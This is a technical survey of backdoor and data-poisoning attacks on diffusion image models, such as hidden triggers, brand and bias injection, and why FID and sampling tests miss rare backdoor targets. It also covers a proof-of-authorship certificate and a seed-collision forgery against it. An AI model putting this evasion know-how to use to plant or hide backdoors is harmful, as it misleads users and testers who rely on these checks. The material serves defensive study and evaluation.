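An attack can also alter the features that the network computes from its input. If training makes the internal representation of a triggered picture similar to that of a target picture, the later layers will denoise the triggered picture as if it were the target. BadRSSD, an attack from 2026, does this to diffusion models that learn such representations as part of their training.

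## How does a backdoor change the distribution of outputs?

A backdoor can completely change the distribution of images a model makes when the trigger is present, while leaving the distribution of images it makes from random starting noise almost unchanged. An ordinary user or an outside tester would see images from the second distribution.

### Fixed targets and the loss of diversity

When the target is one fixed picture, the starting noise almost stops mattering. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues write the ideal triggered output as a Gaussian with the target as its mean and a variance of zero. Their earlier attack, BadDiffusion, came close to this, with a mean squared error of 0.0043 for the hat target. Chou and colleagues averaged such errors over 10,000 triggered noises. An error of this kind also limits how much triggered images can differ from each other. If $X$ and $X'$ are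 two independent triggered outputs and $y$ is the target, then for each pixel

$$E(X-X')^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) \le 2\,E(X-y)^2 .$$

Two triggered images therefore had an average squared difference of at most 0.0086. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, that is a typical difference of less than 5% of the range.

Later attacks get similar results with less poisoned data. At a 5% poisoning rate, *UIBDiffusion* (2024) reports a structural similarity to the target of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for BadDiffusion. *TooBad* (2026), an attack that optimises its trigger, succeeded 68.4% of the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned and 93% of the time with 1%, while the average similarity rose from 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.2%, about a third of the triggered outputs failed, so the outputs still varied a good deal.

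Some backdoor detectors treat near-identical images from different seeds as a warning sign, but clean models produce them too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, generated four images per prompt from different seeds and averaged the similarity of every pair. Some prompts gave almost the same image each time on an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. These prompts were concentrated among training examples that the model had learned unusually well. They also differed from model to model, so Huang and colleagues propose using them to identify stolen models.

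The problem extends beyond a few odd prompts. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) reports that diffusion models often return nearly identical results for a fixed prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes the same loss of diversity in distilled models, which are trained to generate an image in only a few steps. Low diversity is better evidence of a backdoor if a trusted copy of the same model gives varied images for the same prompt. A different clean model is a poor substitute because the prompts that produce repetitive images differ between models.

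### Targets that stay diverse

A backdoor can also shift the distribution without narrowing it. In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) made image generators add brands to pictures of food and drink: McDonald's for "burger", Starbucks for "coffee" and Coca-Cola for "drink". The user still gets a different burger from each seed, but it is usually branded.

Vice and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion in three places. The simplest attack added a rule to the tokenizer, the software that splits a prompt into units for the text encoder. The second retrained the text encoder and the third retrained the denoiser, each on 250 branded pictures per product. A classifier then labeled each generated image as the product, the brand, or neither. A separate program captioned each image, and the researchers counted how often the captions included the brand.

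| Altered component | Classified as the brand | Caption names the brand | Classified as product or brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 47% | 12% | 87% |
| Text encoder | 88% | 39% | 95% |
| Denoiser | 76% | 25% | 92% |

Judging by the paper's reported increases, the classifier assigned the brand label to about 14% of the clean model's images. The attacks clearly work, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. The classifier may count a plain burger that looks like a McDonald's one, and the captioning program may miss a small logo.

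Social bias is another target of this kind. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, used pairs of ordinary words as triggers, so that "doctor" and "reading" together produce a dark-skinned doctor. They trained on 400 poisoned images per backdoor, with captions that didn't mention the biased feature. They included clean images for each word alone to teach the model to respond only to the pair. For the main test, they wrote 300 varied prompts per backdoor and generated 20 images per prompt. A vision-language model checked each image for the biased feature. The table gives the share of images with that feature for five of the six backdoors.

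| Trigger words | Biased feature | Both words: clean → backdoored | One word: clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% → 64.6% | 4.4% → 9.8% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% → 68.8% | 27.6% → 36.2% |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 8.6% → 68.5% | 15.3% → 48.8% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% → 80.8% | 13.2% → 32.6% |
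| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% → 47.4% | 6.6% → 9.9% |

The backdoor hardly changed how well images matched their prompts. In the doctor example, the match scored 20.1 with the backdoor and 20.2 without it. But the attack sometimes took effect without its full trigger. When the prompt contained only one of the two words "professor" and "cinematic", the share of female professors still more than tripled.

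Measuring the spread of the outputs would not reveal the doctor backdoor. A feature that is present with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so when the backdoor raises the feature's rate from 18.2% to 80.8%, the variance only rises from 0.149 to 0.155.

A backdoor is easy to detect when the tester knows what to count. Suppose a tester generates ten independent images of doctors reading and flags the model if at least five of the doctors are dark-skinned. At the rates in the table, this test would catch the backdoored model more than 99% of the time and wrongly flag the clean one about 2% of the time. It is harder to know which two words to combine and which feature to count. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that makes detection harder still, because its bias, such as a slightly negative tone, has no fixed visual feature.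 The attack shifts the prompt's embedding in a general direction and adjusts the shift to each prompt, so the bias looks different in different scenes.

### Outputs from random noise

For a given prompt, let $P$ be the distribution of the clean model's outputs over random starting noises, and let $R$ be the distribution of target outputs. If a fraction $c$ of the noises leads to the target, the backdoored model's outputs follow the mixture

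$$Q = (1-c)\,P + c\,R .$$

The fraction $c$ is the *target share*. The formula assumes that the backdoor leaves all other outputs unchanged. In practice, retraining also changes ordinary images slightly. A tester with a clean copy of the model could detect these changes too, but harmless retraining causes similar ones.

With a well-made prompt trigger, the target share is near 0 for ordinary prompts and near 1 for prompts that contain the trigger. The leaky "spying" backdoor had a target share of 18% on ordinary prompts. With BadDiffusion's triggers, the share is practically 0.

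The share of poisoned training data is not a reliable guide to $c$. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) poisoned a Stable Diffusion model's training data without changing the training procedure. They pasted a small patch onto pictures that didn't show garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". These pictures made up 10% of the training set. If the ten classes in the data were about equal in size, roughly half of the pictures with that caption had the patch.

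When Pan and colleagues gave the trained model the same caption, 73.4% of its images had the patch. In 54% of the images, the patch appeared with the wrong object, and in 19.4% it appeared with a garbage truck, a combination absent from the training data. But at a 1% poisoning rate, most of the patched images showed garbage trucks. The model therefore did more than reproduce the poisoned pictures in proportion, and $R$ can include images unlike any the attacker supplied.

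#### Changes in mean and variance

Consider one coordinate of the latent. Let its mean and variance be $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P^2$ in clean outputs and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R^2$ in target outputs, and let $\Delta = \mu_R - \mu_P$. The mean of the mixture is

$$\mu_Q = (1-c)\mu_P + c\mu_R = \mu_P + c\Delta .$$

The average of the squared coordinate is $(1-c)(\sigma_P^2+\mu_P^2) + c(\sigma_R^2+\mu_R^2)$. Subtracting $\mu_Q^2$ gives the variance:

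$$\sigma_Q^2 = (1-c)\,\sigma_P^2 + c\,\sigma_R^2 + c(1-c)\,\Delta^2 .$$

The last term is the variation from switching between clean and target images. It can offset the loss of diversity within the target images.

Take $c = 0.01$, a clean coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fixed target with no variance of its own.

| Target's distance from the clean mean | Mean of the mixture | Variance of the mixture |
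|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.079 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.346 |

A backdoor target one standard deviation from the mean barely changes the variance. Even a target three standard deviations away shifts the mean by only 0.03 standard deviations. A tester would need about 4,500 images to reduce the standard error of the mean to half that shift.

The effect is much larger when many coordinates move together. The backdoor adds $c(1-c)\Delta_i\Delta_j$ to the covariance of coordinates $i$ and $j$, because both take their target values in the same images. Suppose all 16,384 coordinates are independent with variance 1 in clean outputs, and the target is one standard deviation from the mean in each. Any two coordinates then have a correlation of only about 0.01 in magnitude, but along the line from the clean mean to the target, the variance rises from 1 to about 163.

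The same formula applies to a trigger that works only some of the time. If the trigger succeeds 68.4% of the time, its failures look like clean outputs, and the other assumptions are unchanged, the correlation between two coordinates would be about 0.41 in magnitude. In clean models, the measured magnitude was below 0.1 for most pairs.

### How many samples a test needs

A large variance in one direction helps detect a backdoor only if the sample contains a target image. This requirement limits every test that relies on outputs from random noise.

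The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For any event $A$,

$$Q(A) - P(A) = c\,\big(R(A) - P(A)\big),$$

and the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the distance between the backdoored and clean models is at most $c$.

Now suppose the tester draws $n$ independent images. With probability $(1-c)^n$, none of them comes from $R$, and the sample then has exactly the distribution that a clean model would give. In that case the test raises an alarm at its false-positive rate, $\alpha$. Even if it always raises an alarm when a target image is present, its power, the probability that it flags the backdoored model, satisfies

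$$\text{power} \le (1-c)^n\,\alpha + 1-(1-c)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{power} - \alpha \le 1-(1-c)^n .$$

The table gives this upper limit on how far a test's power can exceed its false-positive rate.

| Target share $c$ | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
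| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Raising the limit to 95% takes about $3/c$ images, or 300 when $c$ is 0.01. To reach the limit, a tester must also recognise a target image on sight. A tester who doesn't know the target could look for near-identical pairs instead, but this needs at least two target images. With 300 images and $c = 0.01$, this search has at most about an 80% chance of finding a pair of target images, even if clean images never look alike.

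If the tester uses many different prompts, $c$ is the average target share over those prompts. If a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt in a million and the backdoor has no effect on the others, the average share is at most one in a million, even if the backdoor works every time someone uses the phrase. The limit does not apply to tests that inspect the model's weights, choose special starting noise or try to reconstruct the trigger.

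### Why FID misses rare targets

In both papers, Chou and colleagues assume that a user will check a downloaded model's FID and accept the model if the score is good enough. This check offers little protection, because the user generates the test images without the trigger. The BadDiffusion test used 10,000 images generated from ordinary noise. If $c$ were 1 in 10,000, we would expect only one of them to be the target image.

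FID also dilutes whatever target images do turn up. It uses only the means and covariances of image features and equals the smallest average squared distance needed to turn one Gaussian with those means and covariances into the other. One way to turn the clean distribution into the backdoored one is to leave a fraction $1-c$ of the images alone and replace the rest with target images. The FID between the two models is therefore at most

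$$c \times \text{(average squared feature distance between a clean image and a target image)}.$$

If that distance were 300, the two models would be at most 0.03 apart at a target share of 1 in 10,000. Published scores vary by much more for other reasons. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists FID scores from 23.44 to 23.87 for a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 across four random seeds, with attack success of at least 99.8% each time. On SDXL, the clean model scored 29.79 and a backdoored model with 100% attack success scored 30.19.

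FID can miss even a very common target if the evaluation leaves out the affected prompt. In their garbage-truck experiments, Pan and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models on prompts that were not about garbage trucks. The clean model's FID was 22.91, and two models poisoned with different patches scored 22.88 and 22.94, differences too small to suggest a backdoor.

### What the statistical theory of poisoning proves

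A trigger can only leave ordinary prompts unaffected if the model can tell the two kinds of input apart. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their attacker can change the training data but not the training procedure. A fraction $\rho$ of the training examples has a constant trigger $\eta$ added to the input and is paired with outputs of the attacker's choice. The learner therefore trains on the mixture

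$$\mu^{\text{poi}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu^{\text{cl}} + \rho\,\mu^{\text{bd}},$$

where the superscripts stand for poisoned, clean and backdoored data. This mixture describes the training data, so $\rho$ is not the target share.

Wang and colleagues measure a model by its *risk*, the average error in the output distribution it learns for each input. They call an attack successful if, as the training data grows, the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs and on triggered inputs is at most a constant multiple of a clean model's risk.

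Their theorem for generative models covers inputs that never vary in some direction. If every clean input has the same value along a direction $u$, then a trigger $\eta = s\,u$ of any size $s > 0$ gives a successful attack. The proof rests on the fact that a triggered input can never coincide with a clean one. For any clean input $x$, all training examples with that input are clean, so

$$\mu^{\text{poi}}(Y \mid x) = \mu^{\text{cl}}(Y \mid x) .$$

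The correct outputs for clean inputs are the same as before, and so are the attacker's outputs for triggered ones. The remaining error comes from imperfect learning. If $r^{\text{poi}}$ is the poisoned model's risk on the mixed training distribution, then

$$r^{\text{clean inputs}} \le \frac{r^{\text{poi}}}{1-\rho}, \qquad r^{\text{triggered inputs}} \le \frac{r^{\text{poi}}}{\rho} .$$

When $\rho$ is 0.01, the first factor is about 1.01 and the second is 100. The attack still counts as successful because a fixed factor of 100 does not affect the rate at which the risk shrinks. With limited data, though, the triggered outputs could be poor. The theorem also assumes that the learner learns from the mixed data as well as it would from clean data, up to a constant factor. Wang and colleagues do not settle how small $\rho$ can become as the training set grows.

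The theorem fits triggers in the prompt better than triggers in the starting noise, because an unused character can give a prompt trigger a direction of its own, while standard Gaussian noise already varies in every direction. For Gaussian inputs, the paper's only result is for classifiers, and it requires the squared length of the trigger to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples.

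The condition also helps to explain the garbage trucks. The clean and poisoned pictures had the same caption, so the model could not separate them, and a model that learned the data perfectly would have reproduced the mixture. This explains a target share of about one half, but not the rise to 73.4%.

To test the theorem, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the digit's class as the input. They added an eleventh class, labelled "10", whose images were sevens with a square patch in the lower right corner. The model produced patched sevens for the new label and ordinary digits for the original ones, with mean squared errors below 0.01 for both. This result agrees with the theorem, but a separate label is the easiest trigger to tell apart from clean inputs, and the experiment did not test a small trigger. The low mean squared error also does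 not show that the generated digits were as varied as the real ones.

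## How does proof of authorship turn tail behaviour into a certificate?

Lee, Fang and Chang's proof-of-authorship scheme estimates the *chance-match probability* $q$, the probability that a generation from fresh random noise scores at least as high as the disputed match. They want to certify values of $q$ as small as $2^{-50}$, about 1 in $10^{15}$, from a few thousand images. A tester needs about $3/c$ generations to see an image that turns up with probability $c$, so matches this rare can't be counted directly. Instead, they fit a curve to the scores of ordinary generations and read $q$ off the curve's tail, far beyond the last data point.

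### From an identity to a verdict

Suppose Ana wants to be able to prove that she made the picture of the kite. She registers a public identifier $i$, preferably with a timestamp. She then lets a keyed hash function choose the seed for her:

$$u = f_i(m, e, r).$$

A keyed hash function scrambles an input and a key into a string of fixed length, here 256 bits. The key is Ana's identifier, and the input consists of the model settings $m$, the prompt's embedding $e$ and some free random bits $r$. The model uses the resulting string as its seed and generates the picture as usual. If Ana dislikes the picture, she changes $r$ and tries again. She has no secret to protect, whereas *NoisePrints*, a related scheme, relies on a seed that only the author knows.

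Later, Ben posts a slightly altered copy and calls it his own. Ana gives an *adjudicator* the disputed image, her identifier and the values of $m$, $e$ and $r$. If Ben rotated or cropped the picture, she also supplies the transformation that lines the two versions up. The adjudicator then works through five steps:

1. Recompute the seed and regenerate the claimed original, whose latent is $J$.
2. Encode the disputed image into a latent $I$ and compute its *similarity score* with the original, $T = \frac{1}{d}\, J \cdot I$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.
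3. Generate $n$ more images from fresh random noise, with the same settings and prompt, and score each of them against $J$.
4. Fit a distribution to those $n$ scores and calculate $\hat q$, the probability it gives to a score of $T$ or more.
5. Add a margin $\alpha$ for estimation error and pass the upper bound, $\hat q + \alpha$, to a judge, who accepts the claim if the bound is tiny, such as $2^{-50}$.

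The score multiplies matching coordinates and averages the products. For two latents with four coordinates, (2, −1, 0, 3) and (1, −2, 1, 2), the score is (2 + 2 + 0 + 6) / 4 = 2.5. The first latent scores 3.5 against itself.

The adjudicator takes its random numbers from a hash of the case's inputs, so it can't pick convenient samples, and anyone who has the model can rerun the whole procedure.

The adjudicator generates the comparison images from the claimant's own prompt and settings. This stops Ben from proving authorship with a prompt so specific that nearly every seed gives Ana's kite, because the adjudicator's samples would also score highly and $q$ would be large. The same rule prevents even honest authors from proving authorship this way for the repetitive prompts that Huang and colleagues found.

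### What the hash contributes

The scheme relies on two assumptions with different roles. Assumption A1 concerns the hash function and does not depend on the type of output the model produces.

To claim Ana's picture, Ben needs inputs that lead to a similar picture under his own identifier. He could look for a collision, meaning different inputs that hash to exactly Ana's seed. Or he could look for another seed whose picture happens to resemble hers. A1 holds that collisions are infeasible to find and that, for the other approach, nothing beats trying inputs one after another. From this Lee and colleagues prove that a forger who evaluates the hash $Q$ times succeeds with probability at most

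$$Q \cdot p_r + \text{a negligible term},$$

where $p_r$ is the judge's threshold. The threshold is therefore a rate per attempt. With $p_r = 2^{-50}$ and $Q = 2^{30}$, about a billion attempts, the bound is $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. At one second per image, that many attempts would take 34 years on a single machine. A forger who also tries several transformations of each picture has to multiply the bound by their number.

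In an earlier version of the paper, A1 was the assumption that $f$ is a pseudorandom function. That was an awkward fit, since the usual definition of a pseudorandom function requires a secret key and this key is public. The later version instead assumes that $f$ is collision resistant and correlation intractable. Correlation intractability means, roughly, that nobody can find inputs whose outputs stand in some rare, prescribed relation to them any faster than by chance.

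A1 limits Ben to random search, but it doesn't say how often a random try succeeds.

### Where the seed gets shorter

The argument is sound up to the step that uses the noise generator. Lee and colleagues used the generator in PyTorch, the software library that most of these models run on, and argue that any deterministic generator will do. But a generator that discards most of the seed creates collisions that the hash did not have.

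PyTorch's *torch.manual_seed* accepts seeds of at most 64 bits, so anyone implementing the scheme has to shorten the 256-bit hash. On a CPU, even fewer bits count, because PyTorch's default generator uses only the lowest 32 bits of the seed (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*). That leaves at most $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, different starting noises. A random seed then has at least a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of reproducing Ana's picture exactly, so no valid certificate for it can go below $2^{-32}$, even if the fitted curve gives a smaller probability.

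Ben can do better than random generation because he doesn't need to generate any images. He keeps Ana's prompt and settings and varies $r$ until the lowest 32 bits of his hash equal hers. This should take around 4.3 billion hashes, which is hours at most on an ordinary computer. His starting noise is then identical to Ana's, so his picture is too, and the adjudicator would have to accept both claims. Mächtle and colleagues show that searching this many seeds is practical even in the harder case where the attacker has only the finished image. They recovered about 95% of the seeds for pictures from the sharing site CivitAI by brute force, at 140 minutes per seed.

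Lee and colleagues don't state whether their noise came from the CPU or the GPU generator. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* guide recommends the CPU generator whenever repeatable output matters, as it does in adjudication, so the CPU generator is the natural choice despite its short seed. Feeding all 256 bits into a generator that uses them looks like an easy fix.

The same guide warns that an identical seed does not guarantee an identical image. Small numerical differences should matter little because the score tolerates noise, but a changed model or sampler could produce a completely different image. Lee and colleagues advise authors to archive the exact model and software. If the model is no longer available, they treat a claim as unverifiable rather than false.

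### Why the scores have light tails

Assumption A2 is that similarity scores are sub-exponential. Lee and colleagues derive it from the condition that every latent coordinate is sub-Gaussian with a ψ₂ norm of at most some constant $K$. Their measurements on clean models were meant to support this condition.

The proof needs a matching measure of size for sub-exponential variables, the ψ₁ norm. Roch and Ma (2021), in *High-dimensional probability and statistics*, define the ψ₁ norm of $X$ as the smallest $s$ for which the average of $e^{|X|/s}$ is at most 2. This is the definition of the ψ₂ norm with $|X|/s$ in place of $X^2/s^2$.

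Let $X$ and $Y$ be the same coordinate in two different latents. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, $|ab|$ is at most $(a^2+b^2)/2$, and therefore

$$E\,e^{|XY|/K^2} \;\le\; E\left[e^{X^2/2K^2}\, e^{Y^2/2K^2}\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{E\,e^{X^2/K^2}}\,\sqrt{E\,e^{Y^2/K^2}} \;\le\; 2 .$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last one is the definition of the ψ₂ norm. The product $XY$ thus has a ψ₁ norm of at most $K^2$. Subtracting its mean raises the norm by at most a constant factor $C$. The score $S$ is an average of $d$ such products, and the norm of an average is never more than the average of the norms, so $S - E S$ has a norm of at most $CK^2$ as well. Markov's inequality turns this into a tail bound:

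$$P\big(|S - E S| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\,e^{-t/(CK^2)} .$$

The bound holds however the coordinates depend on each other, but with numbers from clean models it is very weak. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, raw latents have a mean square of about 30, so an image scores about 30 against itself. Two different images for the same prompt score about 12 on average. (Both figures are rough, since they come from the scaling factor and the distance experiment.) A genuine match therefore exceeds that average by about 18. With the measured norm of 12.17, $K^2$ is 148. Even if $C$ were 1, a score would have to exceed the average by more than 5,200 for the bound to fall to $2^{-50}$. At 18, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

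Lee and colleagues give a sharper bound for bounded coordinates that are nearly independent when far apart in the latent. It improves the exponent by a factor of order $d / (\ln d \cdot \ln\ln d)$, which is about 740 for 16,384 coordinates. If the unstated constants were the same in both bounds, a margin of about 7 would be enough and a genuine match would pass comfortably. But the constants are unknown, and the measured correlations don't establish the kind of independence the theorem needs. The adjudicator doesn't use either bound in the calculation.

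### The fitted curve

The number that reaches the judge comes from a *generalised normal distribution*, a family of symmetric bell-like curves with density

$$f(x) = \frac{\beta}{2\gamma\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\; e^{-(|x-\mu|/\gamma)^{\beta}} .$$

$\mu$ is the centre, $\gamma$ the scale and $\beta$ the shape. $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability 1. Setting $\beta = 2$ gives the normal distribution, and $\beta = 1$ gives the two-sided exponential. The adjudicator picks the values of $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that make the observed scores most likely.

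The generalised normal is an additional modelling choice that A2 doesn't imply. A2 requires only that the tail eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential. Many sub-exponential distributions are lopsided or have a bump far from the centre, whereas every generalised normal is symmetric with a single peak. Suppose a model has memorised a photograph and returns it once in every 100,000 generations. The scores are bounded, so they are still sub-exponential, but a curve fitted to the other scores could put the chance of matching that photograph at 1 in $10^{15}$ when it is at least 1 in 100,000. The family also includes curves that violate A2, since any shape parameter below 1 gives a tail heavier than an exponential.

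The table shows, for two members of the family, how many standard deviations above the mean a score must be to reach a given upper-tail probability.

| Upper-tail probability | Normal (shape 2) | Two-sided exponential (shape 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ (1 in 1,024) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| $2^{-17}$ (1 in 131,072) | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| $2^{-50}$ (1 in $10^{15}$) | 8.0 | 24.0 |

A score eight standard deviations from the mean is a 1 in $10^{15}$ event under a normal distribution and roughly a 1 in 150,000 event under an exponential one.

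The margin for certifying a genuine match depends on the spread of the scores. If the coordinates varied independently, the rough figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.18. A genuine match would then lie about 100 standard deviations from the mean, far enough to certify it easily under either curve. But if weak correlations between coordinates widened the spread tenfold, the match would lie about 10 standard deviations from the mean, which is enough under the normal curve but far too little under the exponential.

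Lee and colleagues also prove that no test with the same false-positive rate rejects fewer genuine matches than comparing the score with a threshold. The theorem assumes that scores for unrelated images average zero and that scores for matching images have the same distribution, shifted to a higher average. But scores for images from one prompt generally don't average zero, and an exact copy has a fixed score with no spread. The test is sensible, but the theorem is weak support for calling it optimal. The fit does not need a zero average, because it estimates $\mu$ from the data.

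### How many images the adjudicator needs

The savings come from estimating three parameters instead of counting rare events. If the error in those parameters is of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem puts the resulting error in $q$ at

$$\Delta q \;\lesssim\; q\,\ln\frac{1}{q}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The logarithm measures how far an error in the parameters grows on the way into the tail. With an exponential tail, a scale that is 1% too small multiplies $\ln q$ by about 1.01. At $q = 2^{-50}$, where $\ln q$ is −34.7, this makes the estimate about 30% too low. Requiring an error of at most $\alpha$ when $q$ is about $\alpha$ leads to the sample size that the adjudicator uses:

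$$n = \ln^2\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\ln\frac{1}{\delta} .$$

For $\alpha = 2^{-50}$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is $34.66^2 \times 6.91$, or about 8,300.

| $\alpha$ | Images needed by counting, at least | Images needed with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 1,024 | 332 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 1.1 billion | 2,987 |
| $2^{-50}$ | 1.1 quadrillion | 8,297 |

At one second per image, 8,297 images take a little over two hours and $2^{50}$ images take 36 million years.

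The formula gives the order of growth but not the constant factor, which depends on the distribution of the scores. Lee and colleagues set the constant to 1 and state that the error in $q$ then stays below a fifth of $q$ with probability $1-\delta$. That seems much too optimistic. If the scores are normal and the adjudicator fits all three parameters to 8,297 of them, the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives $\ln \hat q$ a standard error of about 2.0 at $q = 2^{-50}$, so $\hat q$ will typically be wrong by a factor of seven or eight. For exponential scores the factor is about five. Getting within a fifth of $q$ with 99.9% confidence would take several million images.

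Most of this error comes from the shape parameter. The derivation treats all three parameters alike, but an error in the shape grows by a further factor of roughly $\ln\ln(1/q)$, about 3.5 at this depth.

The margin $\alpha$ doesn't help much either. In the experiments $\alpha$ is half the judge's threshold, so the judge accepts a claim whenever $\hat q$ is at most half the threshold. This protects against an underestimate by a factor of two, but not by a factor of eight.

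Sampling error of this size may not matter in practice. An error of two standard errors would turn a reported $2^{-50}$ into a true value of about $2^{-44}$, which is still 1 in 18 trillion. The more serious risk is that the true scores don't follow the fitted curve beyond the data, because more samples from the centre cannot correct that. With 8,297 images, the highest score is typically about a 1 in 8,000 event, or $2^{-13}$, so the remaining factor of $2^{-37}$ needed to reach $2^{-50}$ is extrapolated.

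Lee and colleagues offer a fallback for cases where A2 is in doubt. It makes no assumption about the distribution, but it requires many generations. If none of 8,297 independent generations scores as high as the disputed image, counting alone shows with 99.9% confidence that $q$ is below about 1 in 1,200. Lowering that bound to 1 in $10^{15}$ depends on the curve.

### How well it works on clean models

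To check how well the curve fits, Lee and colleagues computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative probabilities. Over 100 randomly chosen prompts it averaged 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This is a close fit, closer than their reported settings would suggest. Their formula gives 332 scores per prompt for those settings, and with so few, even scores drawn from a generalised normal would typically show a distance of about 0.03, so they probably used more. The distance mostly reflects the centre of the distribution. If 1% of generations had scores far out in the tail and the curve missed them entirely, that alone would create a gap of only 0.01.

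They then tested whether the adjudicator accepts genuine claims. For each of 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, they regenerated the original from the author's parameters, altered the disputed copy and ran the whole procedure at thresholds of $2^{-10}$, $2^{-30}$ and $2^{-50}$. At the strictest threshold, their settings require about 11,500 comparison images per prompt.

| Change to the disputed copy | Genuine claims rejected |
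|---|---|
| None | 0% at every threshold |
| Gaussian noise with variance 1, 3 or 9 | 0% at every threshold |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 or 50 | 0% at every threshold |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | 1% at $2^{-50}$, otherwise 0% |
| Small zoom, shift, rotation and shear | 0% at every threshold |

The quality 10 row is impressive because compression that heavy leaves visible blocks. The noise test is easier than it looks. If the noise was added to the latent, a standard deviation of 3 in every coordinate would typically move the score by only about 0.13, because random errors mostly cancel over 16,384 coordinates. The gap between a match and an average image is about 18. If the noise was instead added to pixels on a scale of 0 to 255, it would be barely visible.

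The geometric changes were also mild, at most 2% for zoom and shift, 3 degrees for rotation and 2 degrees for shear. The experiment assumed that the adjudicator knew the exact transformation and could align the images before scoring them. In a real dispute, someone would have to find that transformation first. Lee and colleagues leave open how to design scores that tolerate such distortions.

A forger could also choose the changes deliberately to lower the score, but Lee and colleagues show that this requires large changes to the latent. If the changes have a root-mean-square size of $\eta$ per coordinate, the score can fall by at most $\eta$ times the root-mean-square size of the original's coordinates, which is about 5.5 here. Bringing a match down to the level of an average image would take an $\eta$ of at least 3.3, or 60% of the latent's own spread. However, this guarantee covers changes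 to the latent, while forgers change pixels, and some small pixel changes may produce much larger changes in the encoder's output.

None of the random images in these experiments passed as a match. This is evidence against gross errors, but it can't confirm a rate anywhere near $2^{-50}$.

The most informative experiment is a direct check of the tail. Lee and colleagues tested the extrapolation on 100 prompts at a probability of $2^{-17}$, about 1 in 131,000. The point estimate $\hat q$ was sometimes lower than the true probability, as we would expect from sampling error alone. The upper bound $\hat q + \alpha$, which is the number given to the judge, was not too low on any prompt. If they set $\alpha$ near $2^{-17}$, part of that success was automatic, because the bound can never be smaller than $\alpha$. Still, the check covers much rarer events than an ordinary adjudication sample does.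 A threshold of $2^{-50}$ concerns events nearly nine billion times rarer than the ones they checked.

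## What happens to the certificate when the model is backdoored?

The adjudicator's curve describes ordinary images, but a backdoor can add a target image too rare to appear in the adjudicator's sample. Lee and colleagues argue that a forger would gain nothing from a backdoor. Their argument holds if the target appears often, but not if it appears once in a million generations.

### The argument that the forger still loses

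The attacker is a malicious provider who alters a model so that many starting noises lead to nearly the same picture, which several people could then plausibly claim. The provider doesn't have to run the service that people use. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes a common route, in which an attacker uploads a compromised model to an open repository and a company downloads it, trains it further on its own data and offers it to customers without knowing about the backdoor. Authors and adjudicators would then use the model in good faith.

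In the earlier version of their paper, Lee and colleagues name backdoors as a case where A2, the assumption about light-tailed scores, fails. A1 still holds, so the forger still has to try one input after another. They argue that an adjudicator with about as much computing power as the forger will come across the repeated picture in its own samples and notice the problem. Authors can run the same check.

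The later version states the argument in terms of the target share $c$. A forger needs about $1/c$ tries to hit the target. If $c$ is large enough to make this practical, the target should also appear in the adjudicator's sample. For doubtful cases, this version adds the fallback that counts matches instead of fitting a curve.

The paper's appendices include no test on a backdoored model. One can still check the argument with the paper's formulas, but the results are calculations, not a demonstrated attack.

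### Which backdoors matter

A backdoor threatens the certificate only if it makes most of the picture the same for every seed. If it adds a brand or turns dogs into cats, different seeds still give different images, and a chance match remains about as unlikely as before. Even a patch that fills 1,000 of the 16,384 coordinates identically in every image would raise the average score on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by only about 1.1, while a genuine match lies about 18 above the average.

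Noise triggers like the published ones are also of little use to a forger, because the hash determines the noise. The forger can't add a stop sign to the noise and can only hope that one appears by chance. BadDiffusion's triggers shift the average of 588 numbers by about 12 standard deviations, and random noise does that less than once in $10^{32}$ draws, so a certificate of $2^{-50}$, or about 1 in $10^{15}$, would still be correct. This depends on how strong a trigger the network needs. If half the shift were enough, the chance would be about 1 in a billion.

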